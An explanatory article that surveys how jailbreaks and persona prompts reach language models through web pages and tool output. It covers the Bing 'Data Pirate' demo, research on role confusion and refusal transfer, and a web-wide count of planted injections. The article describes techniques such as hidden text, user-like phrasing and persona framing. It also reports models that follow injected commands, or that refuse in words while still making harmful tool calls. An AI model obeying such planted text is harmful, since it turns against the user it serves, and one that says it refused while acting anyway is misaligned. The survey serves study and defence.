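# Jailbreak and role-play prompts in retrieved text

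## What does it mean for a jailbreak to arrive in a web page or tool result?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work by continuing the text they receive. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with malware or fraud. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model do or say what its developers trained it to refuse. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its users were trading jailbreaks that worked. According to Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks*, the word comes from smartphones, where it meant freeing a phone from its maker's restrictions.

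Early jailbreaks came from the user. Models now also search the web, open files, read mail and call other programs, and much of the text they get back comes from strangers. A stranger can write a jailbreak into a web page as easily as a user can type one into a chat box. The model then reads it while working on a task for someone else, who may never see the jailbreak.

### What the model has in front of it

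A chat window shows separate messages, but software joins them into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model receives them. The software also puts control markers between the messages to show which role each stretch belongs to. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens".

The system prompt normally comes first. It holds the standing instructions of the operator, who built the product on top of the model, and the user usually cannot see it. The user's message follows. If the job needs outside information, the model writes a request to a tool, and the tool's reply, called tool output, goes into the same sequence. Tool output can be a list of search results, a file or a sum from a calculator. Retrieved text is tool output written by someone other than the user or the operator, which includes a stranger's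 blog post but not the calculator's sum.

The markers carry information that developers train newer models to use. In the documentation for its harmony message format, OpenAI gives tool output its own role and ranks it below system, developer, user and assistant when instructions conflict. A trained order of authority like this is called an instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy is learned and does not strictly separate the operator's words from the web page's, since both pass through the same network in the same form. The separation is weaker still in the typical application that Microsoft (2025) describes, which joins the page's text to the user's prompt and gives the model the combination.

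### The vocabulary

In a persona prompt, the writer tells the model that it is a different character with different rules. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character without restrictions that users asked ChatGPT to play. In a simulation framing, the writer says the situation is a game, a story or a test in which the normal rules do not apply. Many jailbreaks combine the two by giving the model a character to play within the story.

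System-prompt extraction means getting a model to disclose its system prompt. Two students did this to Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, in February 2023. Kevin Liu got the prompt by typing a request for it, and Marvin von Hagen confirmed it was genuine by posing as an OpenAI developer and getting it again, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

Prompt injection concerns whose instructions a model follows. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the operator's. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in text that the model retrieves while working for someone else. Neither has to involve a safety rule, so a prompt injection isn't always a jailbreak. For example, a user might override a translation app's instructions to get it to write a limerick.

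Sources disagree about how to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. In *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* (2024), Rababah, Wu and colleagues separate jailbreaking, injection and prompt leaking by their goals, and criticize earlier surveys for conflating them. *The Prompt Report* (2024) calls an attack an injection if there are developer instructions to override, and a jailbreak if the user is addressing the model without any. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) says that jailbreakers disguise a malicious request as a benign one, while injectors disguise user input as a system-level instruction. Microsoft's explainer reserves "jailbreak" for text that someone enters directly, which would leave no term for a jailbreak in a web page.

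### Who wrote it, and what is it for?

Most of this confusion goes away if one treats who wrote the text and what it is meant to do as separate questions. Any author can have any aim, as the deliberately tame examples below show.

| Aim | The user writes it | A third party writes it into retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | A user invents a game in which the model has to swear | A recipe page contains a note to AI readers calling for a summary full of swear words |
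| Harmful action | A user urges a shopping assistant to skip the shop's confirmation step | A product page contains an instruction to put a second kettle in the basket |
| Disclosure | A user asks a library's chatbot to recite its system prompt | A book review contains a request that any chatbot reading it recite its system prompt |
| Changed character | A user tells a weather bot that it is a pirate | A weather page contains a line giving the pirate role to whatever model reads it |

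Persona prompts and simulation framings have no row of their own because they are ways of wording an attack, and the wording can serve any of the four aims. (In the bottom row, the persona is also the aim.) *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a recent taxonomy of prompt injection, similarly sorts attacks by how their text works and leaves the attacker's goal out of the scheme. The same wording also appears on both sides of the table. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, a filter that looks for attack text, lists "Role-Play" under both attacks by users and attacks in documents, with identical descriptions.

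The columns record who wrote the text, which can differ from where it appears in the model's input. A website can add words to a passage that a visitor copies, and the visitor may then paste the altered passage into a chat. The added words reach the model in the user's message, but a third party wrote them and the user doesn't know about them.

Who wrote a jailbreak determines who it harms. A user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker and gets what he asked for, though the result may harm other people or embarrass the operator. When the same text arrives in a web page, the user is the victim, because he asked for a summary and the model followed someone else's instructions instead.

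An attacker who plants a jailbreak in a web page or tool result cannot see the user's screen, so getting the chatbot to produce forbidden content there is of little use to him in itself. If he wants it to disclose information, he also needs a return channel for that information, such as a link with the data written into its address. He gains more by getting the chatbot to manipulate the user or act on the user's accounts. Microsoft lists consequences of this kind: theft of the user's data, phishing messages sent in the user's name, and commands run with the user's permissions. Microsoft also grants that much injected text has no security impact. For example, a hidden line that makes a summary rhyme is only a nuisance.

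### Where the ideas came from

The study of these attacks began with prompts that users typed. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with a tool that assembles attack prompts from interchangeable parts. They defined goal hijacking, which makes the model drop its task and print a phrase the attacker chose, and prompt leaking, now called system-prompt extraction. They attacked 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, written for tasks such as correcting grammar.

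Perez and Ribeiro's main attack success rates, meaning successful attacks divided by attempts, were 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. The same hijacking attack succeeded 13.8% of the time on the smallest GPT-3 model and 58.6% on the newest. A harmless target phrase raised that rate to 70.0%. For leaking, three similar wordings gave rates from 2.9% to 23.6%. The models and numbers are long out of date, but the spread is a reason to be cautious about any single success rate, which depends on who attacks, what counts as an attempt and what counts as success.

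Persona prompts became a genre in early 2023. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 persona prompts and related jailbreaks posted to a jailbreak-sharing website up to late April of that year. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then resolved their disagreements and settled on ten patterns in three groups. "Pretending" prompts keep the question but change its setting, using a character, a role with assumed responsibilities or a supposed experiment. "Attention shifting" prompts turn the question into another task, such as continuing a story or translating a passage. "Privilege escalation" prompts invoke a special mode without restrictions.

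Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts (97.44%), privilege escalation in about 18%, and attention shifting in about 6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt can combine several patterns. The prompts all came from a single site where enthusiasts posted their favourites, so they show what people were sharing, not what strangers put on ordinary web pages. Still, when companies began connecting chatbots to the web, jailbreakers relied almost entirely on personas and simulation.

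In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) delivered attacks through web pages rather than the chat box. They coined the term indirect prompt injection and sorted its possible harms into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields uses almost the same categories. One of their two main test beds was a set of mock assistants built on OpenAI models, with tools such as search and email that returned prepared content. The other was Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could, with the user's permission, read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser from a sidebar. The researchers hid their instructions in the code comments of web pages stored on their own machines, so that the public wouldn't encounter them.

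In the Bing tests, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but the model followed a jailbreak that came in through a web page. Bing did delete an answer halfway through if it plainly broke the rules, but the model stayed in character for the next question. A likely explanation, and the one Greshake and colleagues favour, is that Bing filtered what users typed and what the model wrote, but did not apply the same check to what the model read. The tests don't show that text in a page is more persuasive than text in a chat box.

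In the persona demonstration on the project's website, Greshake shows Bing Chat turning into a "Data Pirate" after reading page text set in font size zero. According to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, the hidden text introduced an unrestricted bot with a pirate accent that was standing in for the usual assistant and had a secret aim of finding out the user's real name. Bing Chat then told the user, in pirate dialect, that the regular chat was offline and that it was filling in. The attack was the secret attempt to get the user's name, and the project page calls the accent optional. The paper also has a pirate, but in a separate experiment with a GPT-4 mock assistant that fetched its instructions from a simulated attacker's server. Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in a preview version of Edge.

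A later persona reached Bing the same way in May 2023, when a man named Giardina put up a web page with a 160-word prompt in one corner, where few visitors would notice it. Those who opened the Bing Chat sidebar got "Sydney", a persona named after the chatbot's internal codename and free of its usual constraints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen* reports that he built the page to draw attention to the problem.

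Greshake and colleagues acknowledge that these are demonstrations. They give no success rates because they found it hard to say what a rate would mean for long conversations that go differently each time. They do report that their prompts often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes. The results were weaker with GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, where the injections lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The 2023 work showed that a web page could set a chatbot's character on the systems of that year, but it did not establish how often this would happen.

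### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user finds a page about sourdough and types "summarise this page" to an assistant that can browse.

1. The application puts the system prompt at the head of the sequence and the user's request after it. So far only the operator and the user have written anything.
2. The model writes a tool call asking for the page. In a sidebar like Bing Chat's this step drops out, because the browser supplies text from the open tab.
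3. The tool fetches the page and converts it to text, and here the planted persona prompt enters. A human visitor sees the page as laid out. The tool may also return what the layout conceals, such as white letters on a white background, letters of size zero or comments in the page's code.
4. The application adds this text to the sequence, behind a tool marker or directly after the user's request. The advice on flour and the persona prompt now sit side by side, and nothing in their form tells them apart.
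5. The model continues the sequence. If the injection fails, the user gets a summary about sourdough, perhaps with a remark that the page contains text aimed at AI systems. If it succeeds, the planted character answers, and it may well supply a decent summary too, since a character with a secret aim does better if the user notices nothing.
6. The user asks a follow-up question. The model again works from the whole conversation, and the persona prompt is still in it. In most of the tests by Greshake and colleagues, the model kept to the injected instructions for the rest of the session.

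The attacker acts only in step 3. He doesn't need access to the user's or operator's computer, or even a website of his own. Greshake told Vice that a comment on someone else's page would be enough.

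## Why would a model follow text it was only asked to read?

When a user asks a model to summarise a page and it replies as a character from that page, it has treated the page's text as instructions. There are three main explanations. Role markers, which label where each piece of text comes from, may be too weak a signal, because the model has only learned to follow them and sometimes fails to. The model may infer who is speaking more from the text's style and content than from the markers. Or its refusals may carry over poorly to tool output, because it learned them mostly from requests that users typed. More than one explanation can hold for the same model, but they predict different behaviour.

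### Instructions and data in one stream

Other software has faced a similar problem. In the 1990s, as companies put databases online, attackers found that they could submit text as data and have it run as a command. Engineers developed ways to prevent this, and processors can now mark regions of memory as data that must never run. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) argue that language models have no equivalent safeguard, and they propose a way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data.

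Their definition treats a model *g* as taking two inputs, an instruction and some data. Take a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra command. Run the model once with the probe in the data and once with the probe in the instruction, and compare the results:

sep(*g*) = average of D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

D measures how much two output distributions differ, and the score averages D over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs together would behave the same way in both runs and score zero.

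A model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute this directly, so Zverev and colleagues instead wrote probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear by chance. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. The practical score counts only the probes that a model answers when they are in the instruction, and is the share of those that it leaves unanswered when they are in the data.

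On 9,160 such items, nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it still answered about four in five of these questions after they moved into the data. Gemma-2B's high score is less impressive than it looks, because it answered only 36.7% of the probes even when they were in the instruction. Larger models tended to score lower than smaller ones from the same family. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, while large ones do both.

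These models are now old, and the test set-up put them at a disadvantage. None had a separate input for data, so the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Developers train models to answer users, so some of the failures are an ordinary result of that training. When the prompt explained which part was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. The average score of the seven open models rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning raised it to 95.5% but made the models less useful.

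The probes were harmless and undisguised, so an attacker needs no skill to produce this failure. The researchers looked only at outputs, so they could not tell whether a model mistook the stray question for part of its instructions or recognised it as data and answered it anyway.

Some evidence suggests that models trained to distinguish trusted roles from untrusted ones learn to rely on cues other than the role markers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) identifies two such shortcuts: the type of task in the text, and how near the text is to the beginning of the input. If trusted instructions always come first in training, a model can identify them equally well by position and has little reason to learn what the marker means.

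### Judging the speaker by style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used probes to measure which role a model attributes a passage to. Unlike Zverev's probes, these are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. In real conversations, users' text has a user marker and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on conversations could learn to detect either the marker or the style. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, for system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only what the marker changed.

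They then tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. The private reasoning passages scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with every marker removed. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

In the version of their experiment that matters for web pages, Ye and colleagues relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, as if they had come from a page. Across four models, the messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output. They call this role confusion, meaning that a model treats text that sounds like a trusted role as if it came from that role.

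Claims about the speaker have a similar effect. A stranger's page should only be able to contain imitations of the real role markers. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to send a private file to an outside server, in 212 templates with different surrounding text. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, and others imitated the headers of other models' chat formats. The templates were ranked by how closely the model's internal representation of the command resembled that of user text. Those that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%.

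In 1,000 attempts on an agent summarising web pages, the command succeeded 2% of the time when it looked least like user text and 70% when it looked most like user text. The pattern held even among templates that all claimed to come from the user, so those claims alone don't explain it. Style had a similar effect on text imitating a model's own reasoning, which succeeded 61% of the time as written and 10% when the same argument was reworded neutrally.

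This is good evidence that style and claimed identity matter, but weaker evidence that a model can't tell text that sounds like a given role from text that actually has that role. In another test by Ye and colleagues, where an agent had instructions to beware of malicious text, plain injections without imitation reasoning succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one of the models. If models simply mistook user-like text in a page for the user's own, the rate should be higher. Ye and colleagues reply that the models have memorised familiar attacks. That may be right, but they infer it from how often new attacks succeed and did not test it separately. They also probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

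### Noticing an injection and following it anyway

In several experiments, models' internal states show that a command is someone else's text. This suggests that mistaking who is speaking is not the only reason models follow such commands.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave models a harmless command, such as a sum to calculate, and had the user ask the model either to carry it out or to summarise a note containing it. They varied the quotation marks independently of these two settings, and in the strictest test they reversed the link between quotation marks and setting that the probe had seen in training. The probe told the settings apart with an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier with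 access only to features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

This can still fit with role confusion, because the models had different clues. Yu's user says plainly what to do with the text. In Ye's relabelled conversations, the marker was correct and every other clue pointed the other way. A model that relies on what the words say about a passage, and gives the marker little weight, would produce both results.

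Yu and colleagues also found that a model can hold this information without using it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the difference between command and data was readable in earlier layers of the network than those where it affected behaviour. The researchers swapped this part of the internal state between two prompts that called for different tools. Swapping it at layers 8 to 16 never changed the model's choice of tool, but swapping it at layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of choices.

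Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap during attacks in a larger study, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next. They tested eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, on tasks, attacks and system prompts that the probes had not seen. The probes scored 0.934 to 0.979. When the researchers repeatedly rewrote injections and kept those that succeeded, the probes scored even higher, with 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. So the models were following injections that their own hidden states clearly encoded.

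A probe that detects injections may be detecting something cruder, such as an urgent tone in the middle of a bank statement. Dong and colleagues found that the signal meant different things in different models. What a model writes is better evidence that it noticed an attack. In 47.0% of 634 turns where the probe had flagged a real injection, Qwen3-8B explicitly noted the risk but did nothing to defend against it. The model had plainly noticed the attack in those turns, so misreading the speaker can't be the whole explanation.

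Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal signals on two newer models and scored successful and failed attacks separately. The table gives AUROC for three of the signals, against the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B: attack succeeded | Qwen3.6-35B: attack failed | Gemma-4-26B: attack succeeded | Gemma-4-26B: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
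| Presence of an injection (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Resemblance to system text (adapted from Ye and colleagues) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention moving away from the user's instruction (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Gupta and Tembey's results give role confusion some independent support, since successful injections looked more like privileged text than failed ones did. The support is limited because they measured resemblance to system text, while Ye's agent tests measured resemblance to user text. Attention predicted success better than resemblance did. But a model has to draw on injected text to follow it, so the attention score is close to a description of the failure and explains less about its cause.

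### Refusals learned from users

The idea that refusals carry over poorly from user requests to retrieved text explains fewer cases than the other explanations. It doesn't explain why a product page can get a model to add a second kettle to a basket, because no model refuses to do that on principle. It applies to jailbreaks, where the page calls for something the model would refuse if a user asked.

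A direct test would compare how often a model refuses the same forbidden request when it comes from the user and when it appears in tool output, with everything else equal. This exact test does not seem to have been published. In the closest experiments, the request always comes from the user, and only the ways the model can act on it change.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents. When the models had tools and an instruction to use them, refusal rates fell by between 15.5 percentage points (Gemma-4-12B) and 84.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%). Some of that drop presumably comes from the instruction to act. But rates also fell by 6.4 to 38.9 points when the models had tools but were asked to answer in words, without the general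 instruction to make tool calls. Probes could still detect the harmfulness of the request in the models' internal states, but the models refused less often at the same level of represented harm.

Two other studies found that models can refuse a request in words and still make the harmful tool call. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), five models made unsafe tool calls for 11% to 54% of the requests they had refused in chat. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. Further training on written refusals alone lowered the rate of harmful calls by 19.6 to 61.5 points in three of that study's models, but three others broke in some way, for example by no longer calling tools for harmless requests. Written refusals can therefore carry over to tool calls, but not reliably.

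All of this concerns what the model does with a request, while the explanation is about where the request comes from. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) varied how text arrives. It paired harmful requests from a user with real, unaltered web pages on the same subject. Eight models received the page either pasted into the prompt or through a tool, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The average was 2.47 for pasted pages and 2.66 for fetched ones. When the model fetched the page first and saw the harmful request only in the next turn, the average was 2.44. The small increase therefore seems to come from fetching and answering in one step, and arrival through a tool seems to make little difference in itself. The user made the request in every condition, so the study did not test requests that come from the retrieved text.

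*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to testing whether safety training carries over to tool output. Models trained only on threats from users improved substantially on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which tools return malicious text, but still followed some of it. Models trained on threats from both users and tools did best. These results are consistent with partial carry-over but don't settle the matter, because a model can fail such a test either by not refusing something harmful or by obeying a third party, and the scores don't separate the two.

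### What a persona adds to a command

A bare command in a web page works only if the model acts on it, and a command to do something forbidden must also overcome a refusal. A persona prompt or simulation framing offers a way around the refusal. If the model accepts that it is a character who never had a certain rule, or that nothing in the conversation is real, it can judge that the rule doesn't apply rather than decide to break it.

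Such text can also be phrased as a description instead of a command. For example, a line on a weather page might describe its reader as a pirate. A model trained to ignore commands in tool output may still accept that description, because tools are only useful if the model believes much of what they return.

The assistant that users normally meet is a character that developers train the model to play by default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this character to a direction in the model's internal activity. Other characters lie nearer to the assistant or further from it along this direction. The paper calls the model's position on this axis "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can move a model away from the assistant end, and so can some ordinary conversations.

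Changing a model's persona can also suppress its refusals, at least in small models. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) recorded how a model's internal activity differed between being told to be compliant and being told the opposite. They then added that difference to the model's activity while it responded to 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 69.0% to 31.9%. Removing the persona component again at a late layer brought Llama's rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random component had no effect.

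Zhong and Li also added the internal signal for refusal back in, which did not restore refusals at an early layer but partly restored them at late layers. They conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, but the persona stops the refusal from reaching the output. This is similar to a model that has a rule but treats it as not applying.

The result calls for caution because a persona defined by compliance is closer to plain obedience than a pirate persona is, and because the researchers changed the model's internals without using any persuasive text. Over half of Llama's altered answers were incoherent, and 42.2% were real compliance. Neither Zhong and Li nor *The Assistant Axis* shows that a persona arriving in tool output has the same effect. Ye and colleagues raise a milder version as an open question, asking whether an enthusiastic product page could make the model itself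 more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend the product.

### Grok's surname

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, took a name for itself from the web without anyone planting it there. Czopek (2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and the episode became a meme.

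xAI then found a second problem in a newer model, Grok 4. The developer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced the company's statement on 15 July. As Willison (2025) quotes it, Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the internet, and "its searches picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'" Users who asked for its surname could then get the meme's name as the answer. xAI described a related fault with the question "What do you think?". Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was xAI's model, and so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the system prompt, and Willison picks out a new line telling Grok to base its responses on its own "independent analysis".

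The Decoder (2025) reports this explanation as xAI's claim. If it is accurate, there was no attacker, and xAI's statement mentions no instruction in the retrieved text. Grok 4 also didn't have to mistake the meme for the user's words. Its training and system prompt didn't answer a question about itself, so it treated a search result as evidence, as it would for a question about anyone else. A model trained perfectly to ignore commands in tool output could make the same mistake. However, a surname is a small part of an identity, and xAI's statement doesn't suggest that Grok 4 dropped any rules when it adopted the name.

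### Observations that would separate the explanations

If role confusion makes a model take a passage in a web page for the user's words, the model should also refuse whatever it would refuse the user. The explanations therefore predict different results when the same wording is tested in the user's message and in tool output, with both harmless and forbidden requests.

| Explanation | Harmless command in tool output | Forbidden request in tool output |
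|---|---|---|
| Role markers are a weak signal | The model follows it nearly as often as a user's, whatever its style | The model refuses it nearly as often as a user's |
| The model judges the speaker by style | The model follows it more often if it sounds like a user | If it sounds like a user, the model refuses it as it would a user's |
| Refusals carry over poorly | No particular prediction | The model refuses it less often than a user's |

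Published results cover harmless requests better than forbidden ones. Ye's command to send out a private file falls somewhere in between, since a user could have a legitimate reason to ask for it. Testing the effect of a persona would require another condition, in which the page describes the model but contains no command or request. If the model's behaviour still changed, neither confusion about who was speaking nor a failure to refuse would be enough to explain it.

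Another approach is to correct how the model internally classifies a passage and see whether the attack fails. Yu and colleagues tried a version of this on Qwen-2.5-7B by shifting its internal state from "instruction" towards "data" during a controlled set of attacks. The success rate fell from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. The classification was therefore part of the cause in that model, but more than half of the successful attacks either did not depend on it or succeeded despite the correction.

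## How common is jailbreak text on the web, and how much of it reaches a model?

In most laboratory tests, researchers give the model the injected text directly. On the open web, the text reaches a model only if a stranger writes it, a search tool or browser fetches the page, and the text remains after software converts the page into a form the model can read. Researchers have counted how often strangers write such text, but they know less about how often a model receives it.

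### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That portion covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

Running an AI classifier over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for set phrases. They collected phrases from earlier research, industry reports and published demonstrations, and identified common patterns, such as overriding earlier instructions, changing the model's role or asking for the contents of its context. They then swapped in other verbs and nouns to produce a list of 3,963 phrases.

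Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases that real injections use, so the researchers checked the matches by hand. They grouped matches that had the same wording and position in the page, labelled recurring harmless groups in bulk, opened representative pages in a browser and went through the unresolved cases one at a time. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a model, rather than describing or quoting one. They accepted every match in a page's HTTP headers, which are technical fields that a server sends before the page and browsers don't display, because there is no ordinary reason for such phrases to appear there.

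More than half of the 27,860 Common Crawl matches were harmless. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected servers, including servers that no web page links to. The total was 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

Only the Common Crawl figures can give a rate. The researchers searched Censys and Shodan only for matching servers, so those results have no total to divide by. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion is about one page in 124,000. By host, the rate is about one in 87,000.

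At that rate, an assistant that read 100 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every three and a half years. But assistants don't read pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Rates were elevated for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even on some of the more popular sites, and low for banking and air travel. An assistant that compares job adverts is therefore more likely to encounter an injection than one that looks up flights.

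### Why the true rate is probably higher

Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound because they searched for a list of known phrases, which could miss injections in other languages, disguised spelling, images or wording that nobody had recorded before. Common Crawl also skips most pages behind a login, including much of social media. If a site shows one version of a page to AI agents and a harmless version to everyone else, the archive would hold only the harmless one.

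The gap may be especially wide for persona prompts and simulation framings, because writers can describe a character or a game in far more ways than they commonly word an instruction to disregard earlier instructions. A line that describes its reader as a pirate could contain none of the 3,963 phrases. The list included phrases for changing a model's role, but it was better suited to finding blunt commands.

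The researchers' figures don't measure how many injections the search missed. Estimating that would require reading a random sample of pages that contained none of the phrases, and at a rate of one page in 124,000, the sample would have to be very large.

### Jailbreak wording with other aims

Most of the injections are copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all instances. The most common is a command for the model to drop its instructions and return random numbers, which appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, a request for a story on a given subject, appears on 1,463 pages across just two hosts.

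The researchers identified techniques by scoring each template with a language classifier and then checking the results by hand. The classifier detected jailbreak framing in 289 templates, but the reviewers confirmed it in only 185. The table gives the counts for the techniques closest to those in jailbreaks that users type.

| Technique | Instances | Share of all 15,387 | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
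| Task override: replaces the model's current task | 15,309 | 99% | 2,034 |
| Jailbreak framing: lifts restrictions or announces an unrestricted mode | 6,694 | 43% | 1,821 |
| Role play: asks the model to act as a character | 325 | 2% | 47 |
| Identity rewriting: tells the model that it is something else | 95 | 0.6% | 18 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can use several techniques. Khodayari and colleagues also break the techniques down by aim, but summing those figures would overcount, because an injection with two aims appears under both. The role-play counts for the six broad aims add up to 594, although only 325 injections use role play.

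The 99% for task override partly reflects the search, since many of the phrases on the search list were overrides. The low figure for role play is more surprising, because 97% of the user jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues collected in 2023 used some form of pretending. Enthusiasts wrote those prompts to get forbidden answers for themselves, whereas someone who plants text on a page usually wants a machine to stop, go wrong or say something flattering. A blunt command is enough for those purposes, and adding a character helps little.

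The 43% for jailbreak framing needs care for a similar reason. It describes the text's wording, which mostly serves aims that have little to do with forbidden content. Of the 2,141 injections meant to protect personal information, 1,934 have this framing. When the researchers sorted injections by aim, they found only 32 meant to remove a model's constraints, on eight pages and five hosts. One tells the model that it has become a virtual character and that morals and laws no longer apply to it. The labels are rough, since only 14 of the 32 also count as jailbreak framing. Still, text meant to free a model from its rules is far rarer on the web than text worded like a jailbreak.

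Attempts to extract the system prompt are even rarer. The researchers found nine, on six hosts, and four more injections meant to obtain secrets such as access keys. At least one includes an email address where a model able to send mail could send its reply.

### Who plants the text, and why

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6% came from people who post content on someone else's platform, such as employers on a job board, and 1.8% came from users who leave comments. The comments matter more than their share suggests, because anyone can leave one. The 220 injections in comments and similar posts were spread over 81 hosts, while the 9,731 by site operators were on 179 hosts.

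Many of these operators are defending their content. Khodayari and colleagues count 4,093 injections that aim to protect data, for example by forbidding AI companies to train on a page or reuse a biography. Another 3,096 try to expose bots. An employer may ask any AI that fills in the application form to include a particular phrase, so that the employer can spot automated applications. Another 598 work as traps, for instance by asking the model to visit a particular address so that the visit can be detected.

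The largest category is disruption, with 8,894 injections, most of which are requests for nonsense or endless repetition. The researchers class these as offensive, but attack and defence are hard to tell apart here. One version of the random-numbers prompt includes a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its writer is plainly using the nonsense to keep scrapers away. Only 157 injections are meant to make a model run a destructive or otherwise harmful command.

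Another 1,521 injections are meant to improve someone's reputation. Their writers want positive reviews, a page cited as the authority on its subject or, in 48 cases, a job candidate ranked first. In another 2,632 cases, the researchers could tell that the writer wanted to override the model's task but not why. These categories overlap too, because one injection can have several aims.

These instructions are usually aimed at crawlers or scrapers that collect pages in bulk. A person's assistant may read the same page and follow them, but it was seldom the target. In the 2023 Bing demonstration, by contrast, the hidden "Data Pirate" text was meant to deceive the person using the chatbot.

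### How much is hidden, and how long it lasts

About 87% of the injections are invisible to a human visitor. Khodayari and colleagues found 70% in places that a browser never displays. More than half of all the injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, usually in fields that site operators had made up for the purpose, such as X-AI. Others were in comments in the page's code, metadata or structured data, which consists of machine-readable facts that sites provide for search engines.

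The remaining 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. In January 2026, the researchers loaded those pages in a browser to see which injections were visible. They found 2,703 hidden by styling and only 236 visible. The most common way to hide the text was low contrast with the background, followed by covering it with another element, placing it outside the visible area and shrinking it. Many pages combined several methods.

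The evidence shows that the hidden text is meant for machines, but not whether it is malicious. A site operator may hide a message to scrapers to avoid distracting readers, and an attacker may hide one to keep the user from noticing it.

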